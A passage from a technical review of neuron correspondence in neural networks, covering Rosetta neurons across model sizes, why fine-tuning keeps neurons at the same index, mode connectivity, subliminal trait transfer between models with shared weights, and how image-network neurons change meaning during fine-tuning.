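Studies of neurons in general are consistent with this, since most neurons are unmatched. *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and identified the category of text, such as a particular programming language, that affected each neuron most distinctively. The response to this category stood out less in larger models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could understand individual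 neurons in image models and found that larger models were no easier to interpret. Such averages could easily hide a small group of increasingly selective neurons.

All of these measures are proxies for monosemanticity. The one based on outgoing weights ignores a neuron's effect on later layers. Judgements based on pictures depend on how broad a feature can be, since a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if "mammal" counts as a feature and two if only species do. The averages also don't track individual features from small models to large ones, so they could rise because the same features get more monosemantic neurons, as the theory predicts, or because the newly matched neurons respond to narrower features.

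Dravid and colleagues also took the 20 passages from the Pile that most activated each Rosetta neuron, and compared each text category's share of those passages with its share of the whole collection. In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics were more overrepresented, while general prose and conversation were less common. Random samples of unmatched neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the shift was not due to larger models seeing more code.

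Dravid and colleagues interpret this shift as the budget extending to rarer features in larger models. But code makes up 12% of the text they used and conversation only 4%, so the rarity of a category can't explain the shift by itself. The rarity of individual features within each category may matter more, but the test doesn't measure it.

### The JavaScript neuron

One Rosetta neuron, in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, could pick out JavaScript from a mixed collection of code. Dravid and colleagues matched it with a neuron in OPT using text from the Pile, and a language model labelled it a JavaScript neuron based on the passages that activated it most. They then tested it on CodeSearchNet, which contains functions in six programming languages and is about 6% JavaScript.

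They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and selected from the top until they had as much text as the whole JavaScript portion. They scored the selection by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript functions that were selected. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98. An unmatched neuron in the same layer, also labelled as JavaScript-related, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected from random selection. This unmatched neuron responded to web programming more broadly, including PHP.

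To test whether the selection was useful, they trained a GPT-2 model further on each set of functions and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower means better predictions. The original model scored 6.73. Training on the Rosetta neuron's selection reduced this to 3.02, almost the same as the 3.01 from true JavaScript. The unmatched neuron's selection gave 3.23, and a random selection gave 3.59.

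Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language of each function also scored 0.98, so the neuron selected functions no better than an ordinary prompt. Using the neuron was twice as fast because the model only had to run up to layer 16. The experiment shows how selective a Rosetta neuron can be, but it tested only one neuron of each kind, so it can't show how large the difference usually is. It also didn't test whether the matching OPT neuron would select the same functions.

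In a broader test of whether Rosetta neurons matter to the model, Dravid and colleagues set to zero all 2,672 that Pythia-160M shared with GPT-2. The model's predictions became much worse than when they disabled the same number of unmatched neurons in each layer. Because the two groups were matched by layer, depth can't explain the difference, but the unmatched neurons may have had smaller weights, which could also explain the result.

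### How much depends on the assumptions?

An observed exponent of 0.68 would mean β is about 1.47. But without a separate measurement of each feature's importance, any exponent below 1 would fit the theory equally well. If β were below 1, the number of matches would be proportional to N by the same calculation, so the share would not fall.

The assumption that features always outnumber neurons is also essential. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes networks with a fixed set of 512 features. Larger networks had more monosemantic neurons, and once neurons outnumbered features, adding more mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. If real models eventually ran out of useful features to learn, their matched share could stop falling.

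A less obvious assumption is that isolation has no upper limit. In the example with β = 2, the first feature takes about two thirds of the budget in both networks. The budget represents the total variance allowed across all activations, so one neuron would have to account for about two thirds of it, which is implausible. In Scherlis and colleagues' toy model, no feature can take more than one dimension. If importance follows the same power law, their formula makes the number of fully isolated features proportional to the number of neurons, so the share stays constant.

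The predicted fall in share also depends on the logarithm. If the benefit of isolating a feature were the reduction in squared error, log(1 + s) would become s/(1 + s), and with β = 1.47 the number of matches would again be proportional to N. Superposition explains why mixed neurons fail to match, but it predicts a falling share only with these further assumptions. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the power law from how networks train.

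Their matching rule is also looser than the theory. In the theory, they require τ to be above 1 (a correlation above 0.5), but the matching rule has no minimum and can pair weakly correlated neurons. For Pythia-160M, Dravid and colleagues counted 3,156 matches, while Gurnee and colleagues found only about 460 universal neurons with a stricter test. Many Rosetta neurons would therefore probably fail that test, so the correlation between two matched neurons should be checked before an explanation of one is applied to the other.

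It is also unclear whether the number of strong matches grows with model size. Gurnee and colleagues found fewer universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, although an exponent of 0.6 would predict about 80% more. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the evidence that the share falls is stronger than the evidence that the number of strong matches grows.

### The same information in different neurons

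A rival explanation is that two networks represent the same information but divide it among neurons along different axes. Khosla and Williams call this the arbitrary basis hypothesis, as opposed to a convergent basis, where the neurons themselves tend to match. Their rotation experiments favoured a convergent basis, even between image networks with different designs or training datasets. But the experiments tested whether neurons align better than random axes do, which can be true even if most neurons have no close counterpart.

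Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found evidence for a position between the two. Working layer by layer through a trained image network, they randomly rotated the values entering a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not undo the damage, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The network therefore can't use just any rotation of its axes.

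However, separately trained networks did not end up with the same suitable axes. When Brown and colleagues matched neurons one-to-one, the average correlation stayed almost constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the average correlation between two untrained networks. A nearly constant average is compatible with a falling share of Rosetta neurons, because the fall would barely change an average over all neurons. If Rosetta neurons had a correlation of 0.9 and the rest 0.3, a fall in the Rosetta share from 10% to 5% would lower the average only from 0.36 to 0.33.

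The two hypotheses coincide under ideal conditions. Yamins and Nayebi extend their theorem to show that if two networks have only as many neurons as a hard task requires, a linear match between their final layers is enough to make the neurons in earlier layers match. The theorem also suggests another reason the share of matching neurons could fall as layers widen. If the width of a layer grows faster than the number of neurons the task requires, the theorem guarantees matches for a smaller share of the layer. This guarantee is only a minimum, so the actual share could be higher.

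Claims that larger networks share the same space need baselines too. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tests whether representations converge as models grow, even between images and text. CKA, the whole-layer score, is roughly d/n for two unrelated layers with d neurons each, when the number of inputs n is much larger than d. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, this is about 0.1, and for a fixed number of inputs it rises as layers get wider. Deeper models also tend to score higher when the comparison uses the most similar pair of layers, because they have more pairs to choose from. When the paper corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another, but this can happen without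 the models having the same space or the same neurons.

A linear prediction test can help distinguish a rotated space from different packings of the same features. If network B has only rotated A's axes, each neuron in A exactly equals a weighted sum of B's neurons. If the networks superpose the same features differently, a weighted sum generally can't reproduce A's neurons exactly. A method that first tries to separate the features, such as a sparse autoencoder, might still find them in both networks. Li and colleagues' poor linear predictions in deeper layers count against a simple rotation, but they aren't strong evidence for superposition either, because the fitting procedure was flawed.

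## Why does fine-tuning from shared weights keep neurons comparable?

A fine-tuned network starts with the same neurons in the same order as its base model, and ordinary training doesn't reward reordering them. Neuron 52 of the fine-tuned network therefore usually remains closer to neuron 52 of the base model than to any other neuron in the base model, so researchers can compare the two without searching for a match. They still have to check whether the neuron responds to the same inputs as before.

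### How a copy inherits its neuron order

In a new network, the random starting weights determine which neuron takes which role. If one neuron responds slightly to curves at the start, gradient descent can strengthen that response until the neuron is a curve detector.

Training itself treats neurons alike whatever their order, a property called permutation equivariance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write it as

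π(A(θ₀)) = A(π(θ₀))

where θ₀ is the set of starting weights, π is a reordering of the hidden neurons, and A is the whole training procedure, including the data and their order. Reordering the neurons before training gives the same network as reordering them afterwards.

The equation holds for plain gradient descent because reordering a layer's neurons reorders their gradients in the same way. It also holds for Adam, a popular optimiser, because Adam adjusts the step for each weight using only that weight's past gradients. It fails if the learning rate depends on a neuron's index. It also fails if training uses dropout, which switches off random neurons, and the neurons to switch off at each step are fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues, who use the property in statistical tests of whether two models share an origin, note that developers of language models have mostly stopped using dropout.

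In fine-tuning, θ₀ is the base model's weights. Reordering the base model's neurons before fine-tuning would reorder the fine-tuned copy's neurons in the same way, so the copy's neuron order comes from its starting weights, not from the fine-tuning data.

Equivariance alone doesn't stop two neurons from swapping roles during fine-tuning. But a swap brings no benefit, and the route there usually passes through worse networks. Take the two-neuron network that illustrated permutation symmetry:

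y = 3·relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(2x₂)

Halfway along a straight path to the swapped version, both neurons have incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 1, so the network computes 2·relu(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂). It outputs 5 for both (4, 1) and (1, 4), where the original network outputs 7 and −8. Gradient descent moves towards lower error, so it is unlikely to cross this region of higher error to reach an equivalent network.

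### How far can a neuron move before it resembles another?

After fine-tuning, neuron i is still closest to its own original in the base model if m < d/2. Here m is the distance between the neuron's incoming weights before fine-tuning, wᵢ, and after it, wᵢ′, and d is the distance from wᵢ to the incoming weights of the nearest other neuron in the same layer of the base model.

To see why, take any other neuron j in the base model. The direct route from wᵢ to wⱼ can't be longer than the detour through wᵢ′, so

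‖wᵢ′ − wⱼ‖ ≥ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ − ‖wᵢ′ − wᵢ‖ ≥ d − m > m

The fine-tuned neuron is therefore closer to its own original than to any other original neuron. If every neuron in the layer meets the condition, matching by index also gives the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance, because it pairs each neuron with its closest original.

Suppose all the weight vectors have length r and are nearly at right angles to each other, as high-dimensional vectors pointing in unrelated directions usually are. The distance between any two is then about √(r² + r²), or 1.41r, so each neuron can move by up to half that distance, about 71% of its length. If two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance between them is only √(2 − 1.8)·r, or 0.45r, and the limit falls to 22%. Near-duplicate neurons are therefore the easiest to confuse, though confusing them also matters least.

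The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the worst case, in which a neuron moves straight towards its neighbour. If the neuron moves at right angles to the line between them, its distance from the neighbour becomes √(d² + m²), which is always greater than m, the distance it has moved. In a layer where each neuron has thousands of incoming weights, random drift is almost entirely at right angles to the direction of any given neighbour, so training noise is unlikely to make two neurons trade places. Systematic movement could, which is a reason to measure the distances, as researchers have done in image networks fine-tuned on art.

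### Why a neuron can keep its place and lose its meaning

A neuron's incoming weights determine how it combines the previous layer's outputs, and those outputs also change during fine-tuning. Moderate changes in successive layers can add up to a complete change in the neuron's role.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that measures curves (p) and one that measures colour (q), and that p and q are uncorrelated and vary equally. A neuron in the next layer has incoming weights (1, 0), so it responds only to curves. For simplicity, ignore the nonlinearity. Fine-tuning then makes these changes:

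| Neuron | Before | After | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, neuron 1 | p | 0.8p + 0.6q | 0.63 |
| First layer, neuron 2 | q | −0.6p + 0.8q | 0.63 |
| Second layer, neuron 1 | weights (1, 0) | weights (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 |

Every weight vector has length 1 and moves by less than 0.71, so each neuron is still closest to its own original. But the second-layer neuron now computes

0.8(0.8p + 0.6q) + 0.6(−0.6p + 0.8q) = 0.28p + 0.96q

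The neuron's activation has a correlation of only 0.28 with its activation before fine-tuning, and 0.96 with colour. It has changed from a curve detector to a colour detector, although no neuron has changed position. Conversely, a large change to a weight can have little effect on a neuron's activation if the input to that weight rarely varies.

Whether a neuron loses its meaning during fine-tuning may depend on how much it overlaps with the new task. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a two-layer network whose neurons already belong to separate tasks, and fine-tune it on one of them. They prove that ordinary fine-tuning destroys what the network learned for another task if the two tasks require similar weight directions. The other tasks' neurons stay close to their original directions if a weaker model acts as the teacher and most inputs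 come from the target task's own subspace. This guarantee requires the other tasks to have more neurons than the target task and to overlap little with it at the start. Real networks don't separate tasks this cleanly, so the result gives a reason to expect some neurons to change more than others, but it can't be used to predict which ones.

### What happens when the weights of two networks are averaged?

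Averaging two networks' weights index by index is a rough test of whether their neurons are in compatible positions. In the two-neuron example, averaging a network with its swapped version produced a network that no longer computed the function they shared. Uriot and Izzo describe the same difficulty, called the competing conventions problem, in genetic algorithms that combine pairs of "parent" networks to produce new ones. When they lined up neurons by correlation before averaging, the resulting networks had a lower validation error than their parents.

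Researchers usually test the whole line between two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, by measuring the error of the network with weights

(1 − α)·θ_A + α·θ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error at its ends. If there is almost no barrier, the networks are linearly mode connected, or in the same basin. The term comes from picturing error as the height of a landscape with one point for each possible set of weights.

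Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this test to find when a network's eventual basin is settled. They trained an image network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and different random alterations to the images. They counted the copies as connected if the barrier between them was below two percentage points of error.

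| Network | Images | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the copies separated at the start of training, every network except LeNet had a barrier so high that the averaged weights did no better than guessing. Frankle and colleagues found that the barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 stayed the same when the copies got a full course of training after separating, no matter when they separated. The lower barriers of later copies were therefore not due to having less training left in which to drift apart.

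A finished base model is well past these points, but fine-tuning also changes the data. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same images, but they did find barriers between networks trained on those images from scratch, even when the networks started from the same random weights.

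They also compared layers with CKA, the whole-layer similarity score. These are the results for chest X-rays, from the first convolution to the last group of layers:

| Pair | First convolution | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and fine-tuned copy | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned copy and network from scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
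| Two networks from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Each fine-tuned copy's similarity to the base model falls steeply with depth, as expected if changes accumulate from layer to layer. The two copies are more similar to each other than to the base model, so they must share some of the changes.

The scores for networks trained from scratch are surprisingly low. Li and colleagues found near-identical first-layer neurons in separately trained networks, though they used photographs, not X-rays. The contrast between the rows is therefore more informative than the exact numbers. Even a high CKA score wouldn't show that individual neurons kept their roles.

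The weights of two fine-tuned copies also ended closer together than those of two networks trained from scratch. For photographs, clip art and sketches, the distance was 178 to 219 units for the fine-tuned copies, compared with 777 to 822 for the others. For X-rays the difference was much smaller, 200 against 255. These distances cover the whole network, so they can't show whether any particular neuron stayed within half the distance to its neighbour.

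### A barrier doesn't mean that neurons have swapped

If networks with the same random start end up in different basins, as the loss barriers between them suggest, their neurons may have changed places during training.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this on small ResNets in *The Butterfly Effect*. They made two identical copies of a network, changed the weights of one, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight could produce a barrier. The same change had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

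They then searched for a reordering of one copy's neurons that would bring its weights closer to the other's. Applying the reordering didn't lower the barriers, and the share of neurons that the search left in place was only weakly related to barrier height. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, though a better search might find a reordering that helps. Sharing a random start is therefore much less likely to keep neurons comparable than sharing a trained start. Early in training, neurons don't yet have settled roles, so the copies inherit little.

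The same search could find no better match than the original neuron order for vision transformers fine-tuned on small images or BERT models fine-tuned on language tasks. This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning leaves transformer neurons in place, but the search improves the match one layer at a time, so it could miss a reordering that requires several layers to change together. The test also compared two copies fine-tuned on the same data in the same order, rather than a fine-tuned copy and its base model.

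Fine-tuned copies of BERT often had barriers between them even though their neurons matched best by index, so a barrier doesn't imply that neurons have changed order. More pre-training didn't always lower the barriers. On two of the five language tasks, they were highest for copies that started from the final checkpoint, after two million steps of pre-training. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, also became less stable with more pre-training. For ResNets transferred between two datasets of small images, however, longer pre-training brought the barriers close to zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that two fine-tuned copies are in the same basin, especially for language models, but a barrier is no reason to stop comparing neurons by index.

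### Lining up networks that don't share a start

If the barrier between two independently trained networks comes from their different neuron orders, reordering one network's neurons should remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of doing this: matching neurons by their activations, matching them by their weights, and learning the reordering by directly reducing the error of the averaged network. Learning the reordering worked best but took far more computation.

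Matching neurons by their weights is hard because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours. No known method solves this exactly in reasonable time for deep networks. Ainsworth and colleagues instead found the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeated this until nothing changed. This method takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

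After matching, wide ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 had no barrier between them. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%. The method failed on narrow networks and on networks early in training. A failed search doesn't rule out a suitable reordering, because there are too many to check them all.

Brown and colleagues found that the average correlation between matched neurons hardly changed as networks became wider, so the success with wide networks is weak evidence that they learn the same neurons. Wide networks may just be less damaged by averaging, perhaps because they have more spare neurons. The absence of a barrier shows that two networks' weights can be combined, but not that neuron 52 responds to the same thing in both.

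*Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) took the path that one network's weights followed during fine-tuning, reordered it to suit a separately pre-trained network, and applied it there. After some further fine-tuning, the second network was in nearly the same basin as if it had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with mild barriers between it and the reordered original. Where it ended up therefore depended more on its starting weights than on the transferred path.

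Transformers need more than a reordering of neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two separately trained transformers with three kinds of transformation:

- a reordering of the neurons in each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that contains the neurons discussed here
- a matching of the attention heads in each layer
- a single rotation or reflection of the residual stream

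The rotation matters when comparing neurons by weight because two neurons with the same function can have completely different weights if their models use different coordinates for the residual stream. A fine-tuned copy starts with its base model's coordinates and neuron order. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the wider literature as finding that straight-line connections between networks usually fail on the raw weights but often appear once such symmetries are taken into account.

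### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is also evidence that starting weights matter. They gave a teacher language model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often. The trait passed from teacher to student only when both had the same starting weights.

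A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + t, where t is a small change that produces the trait. For any given input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J·t. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

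s = η·Jᵀ·J·t

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

t·s = η·‖J·t‖²

which is never negative. So copying the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to cats, can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly towards it. The argument works because a given weight has the same role in both models. If the student has different starting weights, J no longer describes it, and the teacher's change t has no particular meaning for its weights.

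Researchers now dispute how robust the effect is in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and other open models. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and adding a learned matrix of limited rank to each weight matrix, which restricts the changes to a few independent directions. With a wolf-loving teacher, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

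It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. The rank-32 figure fell from 50% to 13% when the student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt but tested without one.

Nief and colleagues used students with the same weights as their teachers, so these results are consistent with the finding about starting weights, but they show that a shared start isn't enough. The calculation also doesn't account for these experiments, because the teacher got its trait from a system prompt and its weights never changed. Subliminal learning is therefore suggestive evidence that changes to weights have the same effect in models with a common start. It provides little evidence about single neurons, because a trait could pass through directions that involve thousands of them.

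### Comparing a standard and a robust network neuron by neuron

Shared starting weights can be put to use as a research design. Suppose researchers want to know what adversarial training does to individual neurons. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average error L(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. Adversarial training, as Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, define it, minimises the average of

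max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At each step, the procedure searches for the small change to each image that most increases the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images.

If researchers train a standard and a robust network separately, they can compare the two populations of neurons but can't follow individual neurons from one network to the other. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) counted neurons by the concept they detected. The robust network had 30 interpretable colour detectors, while the standard network had 2. In a late layer, the standard network had 15 dog neurons and the robust network had one. We can't tell from these counts whether dog neurons turned into colour neurons, stopped being interpretable, or never formed. Engstrom and colleagues also didn't pair neurons between the networks, but they found that maximising the activation of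 a robust network's neurons gives much more recognisable images.

If the robust network starts from the standard network's weights, we can ask how training changed a particular dog neuron. In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) took an InceptionV1 model trained on standard ImageNet and fine-tuned it with adversarial training for about 50,000 steps, leaving every layer free to change. They fine-tuned another copy for about 90,000 steps on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with photographs redrawn in the style of paintings to make texture a less reliable clue. Their tool, Perturber, shows how neurons with the same index in two of these models respond as the user alters a three-dimensional scene.

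In one example, the user altered a picture of a fire engine so that a network would classify it as a badger. Two cat-related neurons in the standard model became more active, while the neurons at the same indices in the adversarially trained copy hardly responded. The copy's neurons may still detect cats but no longer react to the alteration, or they may no longer detect cats. Comparing the two models' neurons on ordinary photographs of cats would help show which explanation is right.

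Starting from shared weights makes it likely that each neuron keeps its position during fine-tuning. Sietzen and colleagues go too far in saying it was necessary "to guarantee that feature correspondence of individual network units is kept intact", because their study doesn't test whether neurons at the same index still respond alike. Its images of what excites neuron 222 in one middle layer look noticeably different in the three models, but such images are a poor guide to how a neuron responds to photographs. The researchers saved 17 checkpoints from the adversarial fine-tuning, which would allow a better test. If a neuron's responses correlate strongly between consecutive checkpoints but weakly between the first and last, the neuron has kept its position while its role gradually changed.

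### What the design costs

Because the robust network started as a copy of the standard one, agreement between them is not evidence of universality. Suppose 90% of neurons in the robust copy still correlate above 0.9 with their originals. This would show only that adversarial training preserved most of the neurons the copy started with, not that standard and robust training produce mostly the same neurons.

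A robust network trained from scratch might also have learned different neurons. In the X-ray experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, a fine-tuned network was hardly more similar to one trained from scratch than two networks trained from scratch were to each other. Fine-tuning from shared weights can therefore show how adversarial training changes existing neurons, but not which neurons adversarial training would produce from scratch.

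Brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate keeps neurons comparable but may change the network too little to be interesting, while long fine-tuning at a high learning rate may change it so much that the shared index stops being useful. A quick way to check whether the index still works is to search the copy's whole layer for each original neuron's best match. If the original neuron 52 matches the copy's neuron 310 better than the copy's neuron 52, the same-index comparison has failed for that neuron.

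### Controls

Without controls, researchers can't tell whether a neuron changed because of the adversarial objective, because of extra training of any kind, or by chance.

A copy trained further on the original data, with the ordinary objective and the same number of steps and learning rate, shows how much extra training alone changes the network. Sietzen and colleagues had no such copy, since both of their fine-tuned models used altered images. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024) provides a precedent, comparing the features of the same compressed image model after standard fine-tuning and after adversarial fine-tuning.

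Comparing two adversarial copies, fine-tuned with the data in different random orders, shows whether a change is repeatable. If each copy of a neuron has a correlation of r with the original, and the changes in the two copies are unrelated, the copies will have a correlation of r² with each other, which is 0.25 when r = 0.5. A higher correlation means that the two copies have changed in partly the same way.

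These invented correlations show how the controls separate three neurons that would otherwise look the same:

| Same-index comparison | Neuron 52 | Neuron 53 | Neuron 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and adversarial copy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Original and copy trained further on the original data | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Two adversarial copies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The adversarial objective changed neuron 52 in nearly the same way in both copies. Neuron 53 would have changed about as much with any further training, so its change is weak evidence about robustness. Adversarial training also disturbed neuron 54, but its new role depended on chance, so an explanation of that role in one copy wouldn't apply to the other.

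Comparing the fine-tuned copy with a robust network trained from scratch helps separate what adversarial training tends to produce from what the copy inherited. Researchers have to search the robust network for matching neurons, as with any separately trained network. If they find a close counterpart of the changed neuron 52, its new role probably isn't peculiar to the standard network's starting weights. Not finding one is weaker evidence, because most neurons have no counterpart in a separately trained network. Researchers can learn more by checking whether neurons that changed during adversarial fine-tuning have counterparts more often in the robust network than in a standard network trained from another random start.

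## How far do neurons in image networks keep their meaning through fine-tuning?

During fine-tuning, neurons in the early layers of an image network mostly keep their meaning, while many in the later layers take on new ones. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, about half the neurons kept their concept label when researchers fine-tuned the network on very different images. The studies that compare neurons index by index date from 2017 to 2020 and use convolutional networks. Recent studies of vision transformers also find larger changes in later layers, but they measure whole layers or count labels instead of following each neuron.

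### Neurons that keep their label

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gave neurons concept labels automatically. Their method uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The method labels a neuron in four steps:

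1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the neuron's map of activations to the size of each image, and mark the region above that level.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked region and the concept, and divide by the number that lie in either.
4. Give the neuron the label of the highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

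If a neuron's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two overlap on 600, the neuron's score for "dog" is 600/(1,000 + 3,000 − 600), or about 0.18.

The labels are imperfect but meaningful. Human raters agreed with 71% of the labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's axes, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the labels depend on the neurons themselves.

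They then fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, to classify scenes in the Places365 dataset. They also fine-tuned a second AlexNet from Places365 to ImageNet. In each case, they compared the concept labels of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning. The label stayed the same for 139 neurons (54%) in the first network and 135 (53%) in the second.

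Many of the changes matched what the new images contained. ImageNet has many categories of dog, and several neurons in the network first trained on Places became dog detectors when it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. One of them, neuron 132, switched from hair to dogs early in fine-tuning. When the network was fine-tuned from ImageNet to Places, neurons 136 and 144 switched from dogs to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Neuron 15 switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and its label changed to "white" and then "crystalline" in between.

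A neuron's label can change when its behaviour hardly has, for example if its scores for dog and horse go from 0.10 and 0.09 to 0.09 and 0.10. Its label can also stay the same when its behaviour has changed. If a neuron's marked region and a concept are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to score 0.04, so a neuron could keep the label "dog" while switching from responding to one part of a dog to responding to another.

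The study also lacks a control network that continued training on the original images, so some of the label changes might have happened without a new dataset. Zhou and colleagues saw neurons change roles during ordinary training as well. In a network learning to recognise places, two neurons detected roads before they detected cars and aeroplanes. However, a fully trained network should change less than one still learning.

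### How the change grows with depth

The AlexNet counts cover only one layer. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) made feature visualisations of all 7,280 convolutional neurons in a version of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet, and of the neurons at the same indices in three copies. One copy was fine-tuned on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, another on pictures of cat and dog breeds, and the third on pictures of flowers. The team published the resulting images, about 30,000 in total.

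Fine-tuning rarely changed more than the colours of the visualisations in the early layers. The patterns changed more in deeper layers. In the top layers of the network fine-tuned on celebrities, many visualisations looked like whole faces.

This evidence is qualitative, and visualisations can be a poor guide to how neurons respond to photographs. Szabó and colleagues warn that people tend to invent stories about ambiguous images, and that highlighting examples is close to cherry-picking. They include a sample of neurons not chosen for their results, and say that claims about the network need quantitative tests.

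Later that year, in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained InceptionV1 to recognise 25 artistic styles in RASTA, a collection of 80,000 images from the website WikiArt. For each neuron, they listed the 100 training images that activated it most before fine-tuning and the 100 that did so afterwards, then measured the overlap, which is the percentage of images that appear in both lists.

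If the two lists were unrelated, each image in one would have a 100 in 70,000 chance of appearing in the other, since there were about 70,000 training images. The expected number in common would be

100 × 100 / 70,000 ≈ 0.14

so an overlap of just five images would be 35 times the chance level. This is a lenient baseline, however. Some images may strongly activate many neurons, so even two different neurons in the same layer could share more than 0.14 images. Comparing each neuron's new list with the old lists of its neighbours would be a stricter test of whether the neuron had kept its own role.

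A neuron that has changed little can have an overlap well below 100%, because the top 100 are a small part of the dataset. If a neuron's activations before and after fine-tuning followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.9 would give an overlap of about 45%, and a correlation of 0.5 would give about 6%. Real activations are usually skewed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Gonthier and colleagues found that the average overlap fell steadily with depth, and that using the top 1,000 images gave the same pattern. The similarity between whole layers, measured by CKA, also fell. This agrees with Szabó and colleagues' visualisations.

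After fine-tuning, neurons near the output became associated with particular artistic styles. One responded mostly to Japanese ukiyo-e prints, and another to Renaissance paintings. Gonthier and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of the styles among the 100 images that activated each neuron most, on a scale from 0 for a single style to 1 for an even spread across all 25 styles. In the fine-tuned network, average entropy began to fall about halfway through the layers.

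### New roles often build on old ones

An arch detector in the middle of InceptionV1 had an overlap of 46%. Many of its top images were already buildings before fine-tuning, and afterwards it responded to larger arches. Another neuron changed more, from a flower-like pattern to house pediments, the triangular tops of building fronts. Others came to detect blue mountains or red and blue drapery. These are selected examples, and Gonthier and colleagues note that some neurons hardly changed and others were impossible to interpret. Télécom Paris hosts before-and-after visualisations of every neuron in several layers.

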